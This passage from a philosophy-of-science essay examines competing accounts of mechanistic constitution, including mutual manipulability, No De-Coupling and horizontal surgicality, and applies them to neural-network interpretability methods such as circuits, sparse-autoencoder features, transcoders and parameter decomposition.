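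Baumgartner and Casini also point to the revised test's effect on the debate over extended cognition, which concerns whether things outside the body can be parts of someone's thinking. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* recommends the test for this debate, but they reply that a test of this form could never show that a device is *not* part of a person's thinking, so it cannot settle the question neutrally. They report that one author had used it to argue that a wearable holographic display is a constituent of how people predict protein structures.

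Craver and colleagues can answer part of this complaint by separating evidence from metaphysics. The four conditions are only a way of finding out whether something is a constituent. On their view, X's Φ-ing is a constituent because it lies causally between input and output, meaning that Ψin contributes to producing X's Φ-ing, which in turn contributes to producing Ψout. The unit d is not a constituent because nothing leads from it to Y, even though failing the test did not establish this. The answer works as long as the meaning of "between" is clear, which is what Baumgartner and Casini mainly dispute.

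### Paths from input to output

The simplest reading is that a constituent lies on a causal path Ψin → Φ → Ψout. Such a path requires that some change in Ψin changes Φ and that some change in Φ changes Ψout. Baumgartner and Casini agree that the experiments are sufficient to establish this but point out that two would be enough. Detection shows that Ψin affects Φ, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that Φ affects Ψout.

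Showing that Φ lies causally between the input and the output takes both an inhibition experiment and a detection experiment. Inhibition alone would also succeed if Φ and Ψin were independent causes of the output, and detection alone would also succeed if Ψin caused Φ and Ψout separately, as x1 does with the idle unit d and Y. Given one experiment of each kind, the third experiment is redundant. The matching condition is also redundant, since a path can exist even if the values of Φ that respond to the input differ from those that affect the output.

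Redundancy is not a serious fault in a rule of evidence. A researcher may want both inhibition and stimulation because either could have side effects, and a mistake is less likely when the two agree. The matching condition is harder to reconcile with the path reading. Craver and colleagues say that betweenness requires matching, so by "betweenness" they probably mean something stronger than a path.

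### Processes and a counterexample

Some of what Craver and colleagues write about causation suggests a stronger reading. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defined betweenness by probabilities in 1956. Roughly, B lies between A and C if C is more probable given B than given A, and A makes no further difference to the probability of C once B is given:

P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B).

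Wesley Salmon objected that a cause can work through a step that makes the effect less likely. For example, a kicked ball may bounce off the referee's head into the goal. The bounce lies between the kick and the score, even though it made scoring less likely. Following Salmon, Craver and colleagues require a continuous process in which each event helps produce the next.

Lying causally between input and output requires more than a causal path from one to the other. For example, the hair-loss drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and hair grows if testosterone falls below some threshold, so there is a path from the drug to hair growth. But if the drug cannot lower testosterone below that threshold, it never makes hair grow by this path. Baumgartner and Casini suggest that the matching condition is meant to exclude such cases by ensuring that the values of Φ that the input produces are the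 ones that affect the output.

They then construct a system that meets all four conditions although no influence ever passes through Φ. It has two intermediate parts, Φ and Ω. Like the input and the output, each is either 0 or 1. A further variable Δ stands for the background conditions and can be 1, 2 or 3. Baumgartner and Casini give three rules:

- Ω = 1 exactly when Ψin = 1.
- Φ = 1 exactly when Δ = 1, or when Δ = 3 and Ψin = 1.
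- Ψout = 1 exactly when Δ = 1 and both Ω and Φ are 1, or Δ = 2 and Φ = 1, or Δ = 3 and Ω = 1.

| Background | Φ without intervention | What the output depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Δ = 1 | always 1 | Ω and Φ, which must both be 1 |
| Δ = 2 | always 0 | Φ alone |
| Δ = 3 | same as the input | Ω alone |

Suppose a researcher runs the inhibition experiment when Δ is 1. With the input at 1, Ω, Φ and the output are all 1. Setting Φ to 0 changes the output to 0, so inhibition succeeds. The researcher runs the stimulation experiment when Δ happens to be 2. Setting Φ to 1 changes the output to 1, so stimulation succeeds too. The researcher then runs the detection experiment when Δ is 3. Setting the input to 1 makes both Φ and the output 1. The values of Φ also match, so Φ counts as a constituent under the test.

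But Φ depends on the input only when Δ is 3, and the output depends on Φ only in the other two backgrounds. If betweenness requires a process from input to output through Φ, the four conditions are not sufficient for it.

A different test gives the right result. The researcher changes the input while holding Ω at its original value, so that no influence can pass through Ω. If the output still changes, the influence must have gone through Φ. In this system the output never changes, whatever the value of Δ. If the researcher holds Φ fixed instead, changing the input still changes the output when Δ is 3, so Ω does carry influence. The same method works for the kidneys, because stopping one from compensating reveals what the other contributes. But the researcher must already know which paths exist and must keep the background stable.

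The counterexample is correct, but it depends on running each experiment against a different background. Φ doesn't meet all the conditions under any single value of Δ. When Δ is 1, stimulation fails because the output stays at 0 when the input is 0, even if Φ is 1. When Δ is 2, the phenomenon never occurs because changing the input to 1 leaves the output at 0. When Δ is 3, inhibition fails because the output doesn't depend on Φ. Craver's 2007 criterion required the manipulations to work in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, but the new conditions omit this requirement. Craver and colleagues could restore it and require the same background in all three experiments, which would exclude this system.

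That would be hard to satisfy in biology, where a researcher may inhibit a neuron in one animal and record from it in another, but it is easy in a network. The experiments on h1 all used the same weights and kept x2, x3 and x4 at 0, so h1 meets the stricter version too. The other inputs matter because on (0, 0, 1, 0), setting h1 to 1 has the opposite effect and turns "different relation" into "same relation".

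One remaining difficulty with the process reading is that many parts work by preventing something. On the input (2, 0, 1, 0), setting g3 to 0 raises Y from 0 to 0.01 and makes the answer wrong, so g3 contributes by keeping Y at 0. Craver and colleagues acknowledge that theories of causation as physical production have trouble with such cases, and they hope for a theory that can handle them.

The other is that they define betweenness for particular events and leave types of event for later work. On (1, 0, 0, 0), h1 lies between the input and the answer. On (0, 1, 0, 0), h1 stays at 0 and h2 lies between them instead. We can say which unit belongs to each run, but we need a further rule to say which units belong to the mechanism for detecting that the first pair differs. Claims about circuits are usually about a general mechanism like this, not a single run.

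### Standing conditions and the bicycle bracket

Neither reading allows the bottom bracket to be a constituent. Pedalling does not affect the bracket, so no path or process leads from the pedals through it to the movement. Since Craver and colleagues insist that the bracket is a constituent, Baumgartner and Casini consider a third reading, on which a constituent either lies on the path from input to output or modulates that path. For example, oxygen modulates the path from a burning match to a forest fire. The match starts a fire only if oxygen is present, but it does not produce the oxygen. The match and the oxygen are separate causes of the fire, just as the pedalling and the bracket are separate causes of the movement.

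Researchers have well-known ways to detect this arrangement. Normally, we can't infer anything about the state of the bracket from whether a rider is pedalling. But if we look only at stationary bicycles, learning that the rider is pedalling hard makes a broken bracket more likely. A researcher could use this pattern to find modulators, and Baumgartner and Casini wonder why Craver and colleagues would need a new test.

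Baumgartner and Casini also argue that the reading is incoherent. If the input has no effect on the bracket, the bracket does not lie *causally* between input and output. Craver and colleagues say that it does, because it is part of the turning of the spindle in the bracket, an event between the pedalling and the movement. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this places the bracket between the two in time and space, but not causally. The friction of the tyres is also involved in events between the pedalling and the movement.

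Craver and colleagues could count standing conditions as a second kind of constituent, alongside those that lie between the input and the output. But every process has countless standing conditions. A bicycle needs gravity, friction on the road and a moderate temperature, and it would be odd to count these as components of how it works. The natural restriction is to count only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle. That would include the bracket and exclude gravity, but it requires a system S with parts, which the new account no longer includes.

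Craver and colleagues concede that there may be more than one way to lie causally between input and output, but they have not worked out the others. It would be simpler to stop counting the bracket as a constituent. Craver's book had excluded background conditions, such as the beating heart of someone completing a word. Returning to that view would leave a coherent account, on which a part must respond to the input and pass on its influence, but it would exclude some structures that bicycle mechanics would call parts of the drive train.

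### Whether constitution is anything more than causal mediation

Even if Craver and colleagues settle what "between" means, they may have explained constitution by replacing it with causation. Their test establishes that Ψin affects Φ and that Φ affects Ψout. Statisticians call this causal mediation, in which one variable affects another partly or wholly through a third. The part is not contained in Ψin or in Ψout, so both relations are ordinary causal relations between separate things. Weinberger had raised a similar objection to Harinen's version in 2019, as Baumgartner and Casini note.

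Pointing out that the part is contained in the whole process adds little. If we call the chain x1 → h1 → Y "C", then h1 is part of C and does not cause C, but we learn nothing about the network that we did not already know from the two arrows. If constitutive explanation is a distinct kind of explanation, it has to provide more information than this.

Baumgartner and Casini add that the experiments do not manipulate the phenomenon, which on the new account is a relation between inputs and outputs. Tapping the worm's head changes the input, but changing the relation would require something like rewiring its brain. In the small network, switching from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0) changes the answer but not the rule that assigns answers to inputs. Craver originally proposed that a phenomenon and its constituents depend on each other. On the new account, Φ depends on Ψin and Ψout depends on Φ,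 but the phenomenon itself is no longer one of the things that depend on others.

*Rethinking interlevel experiments* (Şerban, 2026) extends this argument by examining classic experiments on the action potential. Şerban argues that experiments that meet the new requirements consistently establish causal mediation and do not require a constitutive interpretation. The revision solves the problem of impossible interventions only by replacing a hierarchy of wholes and parts with a sequence of causes in time.

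Şerban considers three defenses of constitution as a separate category: that there are two types of constitution, that constitutive explanations have a value of their own, and that mechanisms have levels. Şerban argues that none of them succeeds once constitution is identified with causal betweenness. This need not make mechanistic research less valuable, because on Şerban's view its strength lies in its methods for investigating complicated causal structures at several scales.

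Craver and colleagues could accept much of this. They write that constitutive relevance amounts to a kind of causal mediation, and they welcome the agreement with statistical work on mediation. They can also say that identifying one thing with another does not abolish it, just as heat did not cease to exist when physicists identified it with the motion of molecules. On their view, Ψ-ing is identical to the organised activity of the parts, so the whole exists at a higher level than its parts, even though all the evidence for what belongs to it is causal.

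The distinction between evidence and metaphysics also applies here. Experiments on the action potential may yield only causal facts, but that does not mean there are no others. A relation between a whole and its parts could hold without being a separate experimental result. *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies* makes a similar distinction in discussing Kistler's charge (2025) that the account is nominalist about the activity of the whole. The charge counts against the four conditions if they are meant to describe scientific practice, but not if they are meant only as a logically possible set of conditions.

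However, this defence is weaker for Craver and colleagues than for someone who thinks that constitution is a further fact. Their metaphysical thesis is that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, so by their own account there is nothing further for the experiments to miss. They can keep the part-whole relation, but they have not shown that it explains anything that the causal relations do not. Şerban and the earlier critics seem to be right about this.

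A more modest distinction between constituents and mere causes remains, because constituents in this sense are only some of the causes of the output. The input x1 and the weights both affect Y, but x1 does not lie between the input and Y, and the weights do not respond to the input. The unit h1 responds to the input and passes its influence on, so calling it a constituent gives more information than calling it a cause, even if the added information is all causal.

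## Accounts on which constitution is not causation

If being a constituent only means lying causally between input and output, constitution is a causal relation. Some philosophers have tried to distinguish constitution from causation without requiring interventions that nobody can perform. *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (Baumgartner and Casini 2017) makes the most developed attempt, the No De-Coupling theory. The argument against Craver's original criterion showed that any cause that changes a whole also changes at least one of its parts by a separate route. Baumgartner and Casini take this to be the defining feature of constitution.

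In the version that Baumgartner and Casini gave in 2025, a part's activity Φ₁ is constitutively relevant to Ψ if and only if there is a set of variables V, containing Ψ and a group of candidates Φ₁, …, Φₙ, that meets four conditions:

1. Parthood: the candidates' activities take place within the region of space and time that Ψ occupies.
2. Coupling: every cause of Ψ in V is also a cause of at least one candidate.
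3. Minimality: removing any candidate from the group would violate the coupling condition.
4. No De-Coupling: the coupling persists no matter which variables we add to V.

Minimality keeps idle parts out of the group. In an example from Krickel, someone stops a moving car by smashing it with a huge hammer, which also breaks the windshield. The blow is a common cause of both changes, but the windshield does not help the car drive. A group that contains the wheels and the engine stays coupled to the driving without the windshield, so the windshield does not belong in it.

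### The first pair in the small network

Let the whole be the state "the first pair is the same", and let M be 1 when h1 = h2 and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary run at most one of the two units is above zero, so they are equal only when both are zero, which happens when x1 = x2. (The rule that equal activations count as "same" is an example of an alignment map, which links states of a network to the values of a variable in a simpler algorithm.)

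Suppose that V contains only x1, x2, h1, h2 and M. Both inputs cause M and h1, so h1 is coupled to M by itself, and the pair of h1 and h2 is not minimal. We can then add a variable to V for overwriting h2 directly. On the input (0, 0, 0, 0), setting h2 to 1 changes M from 1 to 0 and leaves h1 at 0, so h1 is no longer coupled to M by itself. Adding a variable for overwriting h1 shows the same for h2. With both interventions in V, neither unit can be dropped from the pair. No further variable can break the pair's coupling to M, because M cannot change unless h1 or h2 does, so both units are constituents.

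The inputs x1 and x2 are not coupled to M, because setting h1 to 1 on (0, 0, 0, 0) changes M without changing either input. Adding h1 and h2 to the group would restore the coupling but make the inputs redundant.

The theory also allows a part to change while the whole stays the same, because No De-Coupling restricts only the causes of the whole. For example, raising h1 from 1 to 2 while h2 is zero leaves M at 0. Romero's version of the coupling idea requires every intervention on a part to change the whole, and Krickel objects that this rules out wholes that several states of the parts can realise.

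A downstream copy is harder to exclude. The idle unit d copies h1 one step later, so everything that changes h1 also changes d, and d and h2 together are as firmly coupled to M as h1 and h2 are. Adding more causes of M will not exclude d as long as the connection from h1 to d is intact. Only the parthood condition excludes d, because d takes its value after the state in question has occurred. If we described the whole more loosely, as something that happens in the network during the run, d would count as a constituent.

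### Why the inference stays open

Experiments alone cannot establish constitution on this theory, because a purely causal model with common causes can reproduce all the correlations. Baumgartner and Casini instead use abduction, inferring constitution as the best explanation of why the coupling never breaks. The longer series of experiments suggested for *Mimosa* relies on the same kind of inference.

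The conclusion remains inductive because the fourth condition covers every possible addition to V, and researchers can test only a finite number. Claims of irrelevance are inductive too. If a cause changes the whole without changing any member of a group, that group is not coupled to the whole, but one of its members might still belong to another group that is.

In the small network, we could do without induction only because we defined M in terms of h1 and h2. Nobody defines completing a sentence with the right name in terms of attention heads, so to support a claim that certain heads constitute the completion, we would have to try repeatedly to change the completion without changing any of those heads, and fail.

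Both this theory and Craver and colleagues' account make both kidneys constituents of the regulation of blood plasma. On this theory, that is because each kidney belongs to some minimal coupled group, though perhaps not the same one. Craver and colleagues also count the bottom bracket of a bicycle as a component, but on this theory it is not a constituent of the bicycle's movement, because it is a standing condition and so shares no causes with the movement. By the same reasoning, the weights of a trained network are not constituents of what it does on a given input.

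Baumgartner and Casini give two reasons why constitution, so defined, is not a kind of causation. The first is that parts overlap with their wholes, while causes are usually taken to be separate from their effects. They admit that this is inconclusive, since few theories of causation explicitly require separateness. The second is that the two definitions differ in logical form. X causes Y if *there is* an intervention on X that changes Y, whereas a group constitutes a whole if *there is no* cause of the whole that bypasses the group. This difference is real, but I would not expect it to persuade someone who already thinks all the facts here are causal, because a universal claim about causes is still a claim about causes.

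Piccinini's (2017) post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* raises a different objection. A single push moves both a grocery cart and the groceries in it, so there are not two separate causal paths. Krickel replied in a comment on the post that interventionists distinguish paths by the variables on them, and the cart and the groceries are different variables. She added that the argument needs only that the push changes both and that neither change causes the other. This seems right, and it makes the number of paths depend only on which variables we use.

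### Horizontally surgical interventions

A single experiment would be more convenient than an open-ended search. In 2020 Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, described one that could establish constitution conclusively. They accept that interventions on wholes always affect parts too, but require them to be precise within each level. An intervention on a part Φ with respect to Ψ is horizontally surgical if

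1. it causes a change in Φ,
2. any changes it causes in both Φ and Ψ are simultaneous, and
3. it directly causes at most one change on each level below Ψ.

They explain the last two conditions with an amplifier that has two transistors in a row. The first transistor warms a heat sink, which contributes nothing to the amplification. Switching on the voltage changes both the amplification and the heat sink, but the heat sink changes later, so the second condition excludes it. Another heat sink is broken and disconnected. One hammer blow could smash both this heat sink and the first transistor, changing the amplification at the same moment, but the third condition forbids directly changing two parts on the same level.

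The proof that such an intervention is sufficient for constitution assumes that every change in a whole comes with a simultaneous change in at least one constituent on every lower level, and that simultaneous changes do not cause each other. Suppose that a horizontally surgical intervention changes Ψ and a part Φ that is not a constituent. Some constituent on the same level as Φ must then change at the same moment. Neither part can have changed the other, so the intervention must have changed both directly. That contradicts the third condition, so Φ must be a constituent.

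The unit h1 passes this test. Setting it to 1 on (0, 0, 0, 0) changes M at the same step and does not change h2. The copy d changes a step too late, so timing excludes it here, much as parthood did before.

Baumgartner and colleagues also consider turning the test into a full definition, under which a part is a constituent only if a horizontally surgical intervention on it is possible. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, argues that hardly any real mechanism fits this definition. Most mechanisms contain chains of activities. When a touch sets off a worm's retreat, it directly affects only the first neurons in the chain, and the later ones change because the earlier ones did. Most mechanisms also have parallel branches. Kistler lists six of the types of neuron that respond simultaneously to harsh touch in *C. elegans*, so the touch directly changes several parts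 on one level.

In nearly every neural network, the layers form a chain and the units within a layer work in parallel. A new prompt for GPT-2 small changes many attention heads in the same layer at once, so it is not horizontally surgical. But a researcher can overwrite one head in the middle of a run, which directly changes only that head. Kistler assumes that an intervention on a mechanism must begin at its first stage, but this is not true of networks. Whether the whole changes *simultaneously* then depends on what we take the whole to be. Overwriting g1 immediately changes the run as a whole, but it changes the answer only at the next step.

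Kistler's point about parallel parts is harder to avoid on lower levels. A neuron contains many ion channels that change together, and computer hardware is similar. In the usual 32-bit format, changing h1 from 0 to 1 directly changes seven bits. Changing it from 0 to 2 changes only one bit, but hardware stores each bit as a charge made up of many electrons. The third condition applies to *every* lower level, and no experimenter can meet it on all of them. An obvious fix is to restrict the condition to the levels under study, but the proof would then establish constitution only on those levels.

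Kistler also objects that scientists do not look for simultaneous effects. They change one thing and measure another a little later, which is how one tests for causation.

### Whether causal betweenness abolishes levels

Kistler also objects to causal betweenness. If a mechanism is just the chain of activities between its input and output, then each of those activities, which has its own input and output, is just a chain of smaller activities. Repeating this step leaves a single chain of fundamental activities. The unit h1, for example, becomes a series of switching transistors, and then whatever the transistors consist of. "h1" and "the network" would then be only labels for shorter and longer stretches of the chain. Kistler calls this mechanistic nihilism and finds it paradoxical that defenders of mechanisms are committed to it.

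He adds that there may be no fundamental level, and that if there is one, the concept of causation may not apply there. Nihilism also fits badly with scientific practice, since biologists touch and observe whole worms as well as their smallest parts. Kistler follows the philosopher Ian Hacking in treating the ability to manipulate something as a strong reason to think it is real.

The inference that a whole is only a label because it consists of a chain is weak. Craver and colleagues identify the whole with the organised activity of its parts, so someone who touches the whole worm also acts on that activity. Kistler makes a stronger point in asking what makes one way of dividing the chain correct. If nothing in the causal structure favours grouping certain transistors together as h1, the grouping is only a convenience. The loss of levels would not trouble Fazekas, who argues in *Flat Mechanisms*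 that wholes are modules within the same network of interacting units as their parts and do not belong to a higher level.

Kistler wants to keep levels and proposes building models of mechanisms in two steps. In the first, researchers use experiments to build a purely causal model for each candidate part, with tools that have to suit the level they are studying. For example, they touch the worm's head with an instrument of about the same size, record from a neuron with an electrode a few milliseconds later, and watch the worm back up through a magnifying glass. They also stimulate and inhibit the neuron. In the second step, they merge the causal models, using information about space and time. If the neuron lies inside the worm, and its firing comes between the touch and the retreat both in time and causally, they may add a constitutive relation between the firing and the worm's behaviour.

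For GPT-2 small, the first step would be to change the prompt, record and overwrite an attention head, and read off the next word. The second would add that the head is in the model and acts between the prompt and the word. This sensibly describes how evidence about causes can support a claim about parts, but the second step requires little more than causal betweenness and a location inside the system. Kistler, who calls his proposal a raw sketch, does not say what the additional constitutive relation explains.

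His treatment of standing conditions also needs work. He would count stable structures such as the bicycle bracket as constituents and says the same experiments can identify them. But his criterion requires a constituent to be an effect of the mechanism's input, and pedalling has no effect on the bracket.

### Temporal parts and regularities

Krickel's own account, from 2018, divides the phenomenon into stages. A part is constitutively relevant if it lies within the phenomenon, an earlier stage of the phenomenon causes its activity, and its activity causes a later stage. When a mouse swims through a water maze, its starting point affects the activity of its hippocampus, which affects when the mouse finds the platform. The mouse's stomach normally neither responds to the earlier stages nor influences the later ones. Since a part and a stage can occupy different regions of space and time, they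 can cause each other without anything causing itself.

Krickel anticipates a difficulty with parts that are active during the first or last stage, and answers that we can divide that stage further. This works for a mouse but not for M, which exists at a single step of the computation and so has no earlier stage that could cause h1. Her account therefore counts h1 as a constituent of the whole run but not of the state "the first pair is the same", unless we divide the step into smaller hardware operations.

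Jens Harbecke's regularity account (2010) does not use interventions. Roughly, a constituent is an indispensable member of some combination of the parts' activities that is regularly sufficient for the phenomenon. In ordinary runs of the small network, h1 > 0 and h2 > 0 are each sufficient for the first pair to differ, so both units qualify. But d > 0 indicates the difference just as regularly, and again only its place and time can exclude it. Baumgartner and Casini suspect that neither Krickel's nor Harbecke's account makes constitution distinctly non-causal, because both model it closely on causation.

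### How scientists infer constitution

Krickel doubts that scientists make the kind of inference that No De-Coupling requires. In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm looked for such inferences in research on memory. Many neuroscientists have thought that animals store memories by long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons after rapid stimulation. Craver had used this research to support mutual manipulability.

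In 1986 researchers found that doses of the drug AP5 that blocked LTP also kept rats from learning a water maze. Together with recordings from learning animals, this would have satisfied Craver's criterion. But researchers kept testing, and in 1995 they found that rats with earlier maze training could learn a new maze on AP5 even though the drug still blocked LTP. Other experiments also gave mixed results. In 1989 rats failed to learn a spatial task normally after electrical stimulation had saturated their synapses, but in a 1993 study the animals with more LTP learned better. Mice that lacked a receptor in one region of the hippocampus showed neither LTP there nor normal spatial learning, while some other mutants learned without LTP.

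Şerban and Holm interpret this history as a series of attempts to separate learning from LTP. Scientists became more sceptical that LTP is a constituent of memory when these attempts succeeded, and still considered the hypothesis viable when they failed. This history fits No De-Coupling better than it fits a criterion that two successful experiments can satisfy. The 1995 result is the right kind of evidence, because training changed what the rats had learned without producing LTP. Şerban and Holm also cite stimulation that produced LTP in animals that did not learn a smell task, but No De-Coupling permits a change in the part without a change in the whole.

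Aizawa agrees that scientists reason by abduction, but he has a simpler kind in mind, in which researchers accept a hypothesis about parts because it explains an experimental result better than its rivals do. For example, if a worm fails to turn when an experimenter silences a neuron, one explanation is that the neuron's firing implements the turning. The result to be explained can also concern only the whole. Scientists studying how monkeys see motion damaged, stimulated and recorded from a brain area called MT. They first had to train the monkeys to use eye movements to report the direction of moving dots, and they measured how many dots had to move together before the monkeys could tell the direction. The experiments on MT would make no sense without these measurements, which involve no parts of the brain.

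Aizawa's examples support abduction in general more than they support No De-Coupling. A scientist can explain one result by a hypothesis about parts and still allow that a future experiment might separate the part from the whole. The success of the explanation also does not show that the relation is non-causal, since "the neuron helps to cause the turning" would explain the same result. To prefer the constitutive hypothesis, the scientist needs evidence that the causal one cannot explain, and the only candidate these accounts have offered is the persistence of the coupling.

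## What is the whole and what are its parts in a trained network

We can only check whether a coupling persists if we know what is supposed to be coupled to what. Biologists usually start from an organism and its organs, which look like a whole and its parts before anyone has a theory about them. Researchers studying a neural network have to choose both the behaviour to explain and the units to explain it with, and these choices affect which units turn out to be constituents.

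### Choosing the behaviour

Craver and colleagues point out that there is no mechanism of the worm as such, because every mechanism is a mechanism for something. For the same reason, there is no circuit of GPT-2 small as such. A circuit claim about the model could concern a single output, such as the word "Mary" after one particular prompt; the relation between inputs and outputs over a set of prompts, such as all sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other; or a general capacity, such as keeping track of who did what.

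In the small network, explaining the output for (1, 0, 0, 0) takes only h1, g1 and g3, because the other hidden units stay at zero. Explaining the outputs for the whole set of inputs made of 0s and 1s takes all eight hidden units. So h2 is a constituent when the whole is the network's behavior on all these inputs, but not when it is the output for (1, 0, 0, 0). A researcher who tests a circuit on one sentence template and then presents it as the circuit for keeping track of who did what has switched to a broader whole without testing the circuit on it.

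Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue for the broadest choice, which is to explain how a trained system works as a whole, because people who rely on it need to know how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Their example is CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake. Anyone trying to explain how CLIP recognises objects would have started with the wrong description of its behaviour and had to revise it after learning about the parts.

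*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* draws a similar lesson from philosophers' accounts of discovery. It recommends studying behaviour carefully, including edge cases and patterns of breakdown, to find phenomena worth explaining and to narrow down the mechanisms that could produce them.

Kästner and Crook's aim of explaining the whole system is compatible with the principle that there is no mechanism of the worm if we treat the explanation as a collection of mechanisms for many behaviours. Some of these mechanisms share parts. The alternative is to choose one very general behaviour, such as predicting the next word of any text. But almost every component of a language model contributes to that, so the "circuit" would be nearly the entire network.

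### Neurons, heads and connections

Neurons and attention heads are the obvious candidates for parts because programmers already separate them when they design the network. But they may not be parts in the way that a valve is part of a heart. Rabiza notes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that computers usually simulate networks by multiplying matrices, without a physical node for each neuron. A strict mechanist could object that an explanation in terms of neurons is not a full mechanistic explanation because it leaves out the physical components.

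Rabiza replies that neurons are mathematical abstractions of the hardware, so an explanation in terms of them is a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits physical detail. Rabiza also argues that we can identify the components of a computing system by what they contribute to the computation, whatever their material. The example, taken from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that exists only on paper. It still has a tape and a device that reads and writes on it, and their organised activity explains what the machine computes.

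This is enough for circuit claims, which rarely depend on the hardware, but it changes what some of the conditions for constitution mean. The same part of a processor may compute h1 and later g1, and a processor may compute the units of one layer one at a time. The claims that h1 and h2 change simultaneously and that the copy d comes a step later describe order in the computation, not times or places on a chip.

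Single neurons and heads may also be the wrong size to be components. Kästner and Crook count any structure that serves a specific function as a component, even if it is spread over many neurons. They discuss a group of neurons that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The group spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, and no programmer specified it. Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and then traced the connections back to the input. To rule out that the neurons detected only certain curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves with different fills and colours. Finally, they set the weights of a blank network by hand according to the design they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did.

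Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one that a false account of the circuit would probably have failed. The reconstruction shows only that the proposed arrangement is enough to detect curves, and a different arrangement might produce similar responses. But the researchers took their design from the connections of the original network, so the original is unlikely to work in some other way.

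*The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to evaluating circuit claims, proposes a more general way to decide on units. It cites a 2016 map of the human cortex that has 180 areas, with boundaries where several kinds of evidence agree, such as anatomy, function and connectivity. Interpretability researchers could likewise compare the circuits that different methods find, and suspect an artefact where the results differ. This check would be useful only if the methods do not share an assumption about the units, because methods that examine only whole heads can only find circuits made of heads.

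Connections, or "edges", are also candidate parts. A later head reads from the residual stream, which holds the sum of what all earlier components have written. An edge between two heads is one term in this sum. A researcher can change that term and leave the others alone, so the edge has an activity of its own. But as *The Neuroscience Lens* observes, two heads can have weights that fit together without passing any relevant information during the task. Such an edge is not part of the mechanism for that task.

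### Directions and features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for directions in activation space instead. This space has one axis per neuron in a layer, the layer's activations are a point in it, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons. A layer has infinitely many directions, because its activations can always be rewritten in new coordinates, and most of these directions are parts only in a mathematical sense.

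The small network suggests that a quantity must also affect later units to count as a part. We can describe h1 and h2 equally well by their sum, h1 + h2, and their difference, h1 − h2. But three units of the second hidden layer, g1, g2 and g3, depend on the sum, and none depends on the difference. Swapping h1 = 1, h2 = 0 for h1 = 0, h2 = 1 reverses the difference but changes nothing later in the network. The network therefore uses the sum but not the difference, although we can calculate both. The combination h1 + d from the discussion of relaxed interventions also fails, because no later unit takes d as input.

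A direction also belongs to a higher level than the neurons it combines, rather than being an extra part alongside them, because the sum h1 + h2 cannot change unless h1 or h2 does. In large models, the directions overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more things than it has neurons by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Changing the activity along one direction then slightly changes the activity along others, which makes it difficult to intervene on one direction alone.

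Researchers often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as the sum of a few directions from a long list. They call the directions on this list features. Rabiza describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

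Whether a feature can be a part of a network depends on what "feature" means. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that the word sometimes refers to something inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Only the vehicle can be a part of the network. For example, a direction that responds to legal language may be a part of a language model, but the legal language itself is not.

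Even the vehicle belongs only partly to the network. The direction lies in the network's activation space, but the autoencoder computes the number that measures how active the feature is, and the original network may never compute it. The features also do not add up to the original activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a list of 16 million features. The altered model performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

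### Components of a substitute

A transcoder replaces the calculation that a layer performs. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input using many simple units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then trace how these units influence each other on a given prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are, in the first instance, parts of the substitute model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a substitute can have a greater capacity than the original, and so may learn a different internal structure.

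Of the sixteen inputs made up of 0s and 1s, eight have the answer "different relation". As an extreme example, we can replace the small network's hidden layers with eight units, each of which responds to only one of those eight inputs. The unit for (1, 0, 0, 0), for instance, is ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3 − x4). The sum of the eight units, multiplied by 0.01, equals the original network's Y on all sixteen inputs.

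The unit for (1, 0, 0, 0) passes every part of the matched interlevel experiments. Presenting its input activates it, silencing it changes the answer, and so does activating it on (0, 0, 0, 0). It is a constituent of how the substitute works, but nothing in the original network corresponds to it. The substitute never compares one pair with the other, and it fails on inputs outside the set. On (2, 0, 1, 0), the original correctly gives Y = 0, while the substitute gives 0.03.

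Real transcoders are better than this, since researchers train them to match each layer, not only the final output. But the example shows that even perfect experiments on a substitute identify only the parts of the substitute. To support a claim about the original, researchers have to intervene on the original and find matching effects.

Attribution graphs have another limitation, even when their nodes belong to the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues note that nobody can calculate a model's output from such a graph alone. An arrow shows how strongly one node influenced another on a particular prompt, but not what function connects them. A clock diagram would have a similar gap if it showed which wheels affect which others but left out the number of teeth.

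### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's own weights rather than using substitutes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, which trains a set of components to add up to the original weights while keeping each component simple and using as few as possible on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) adopts the convention that components with these properties make up the network's mechanisms. Adopting this convention does not establish that the components are parts in the philosophers' sense. Adding up to the weights is also a weak requirement, because the same weights can be written as a sum in endless ways.

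Bushnaq and colleagues add a much stronger condition. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

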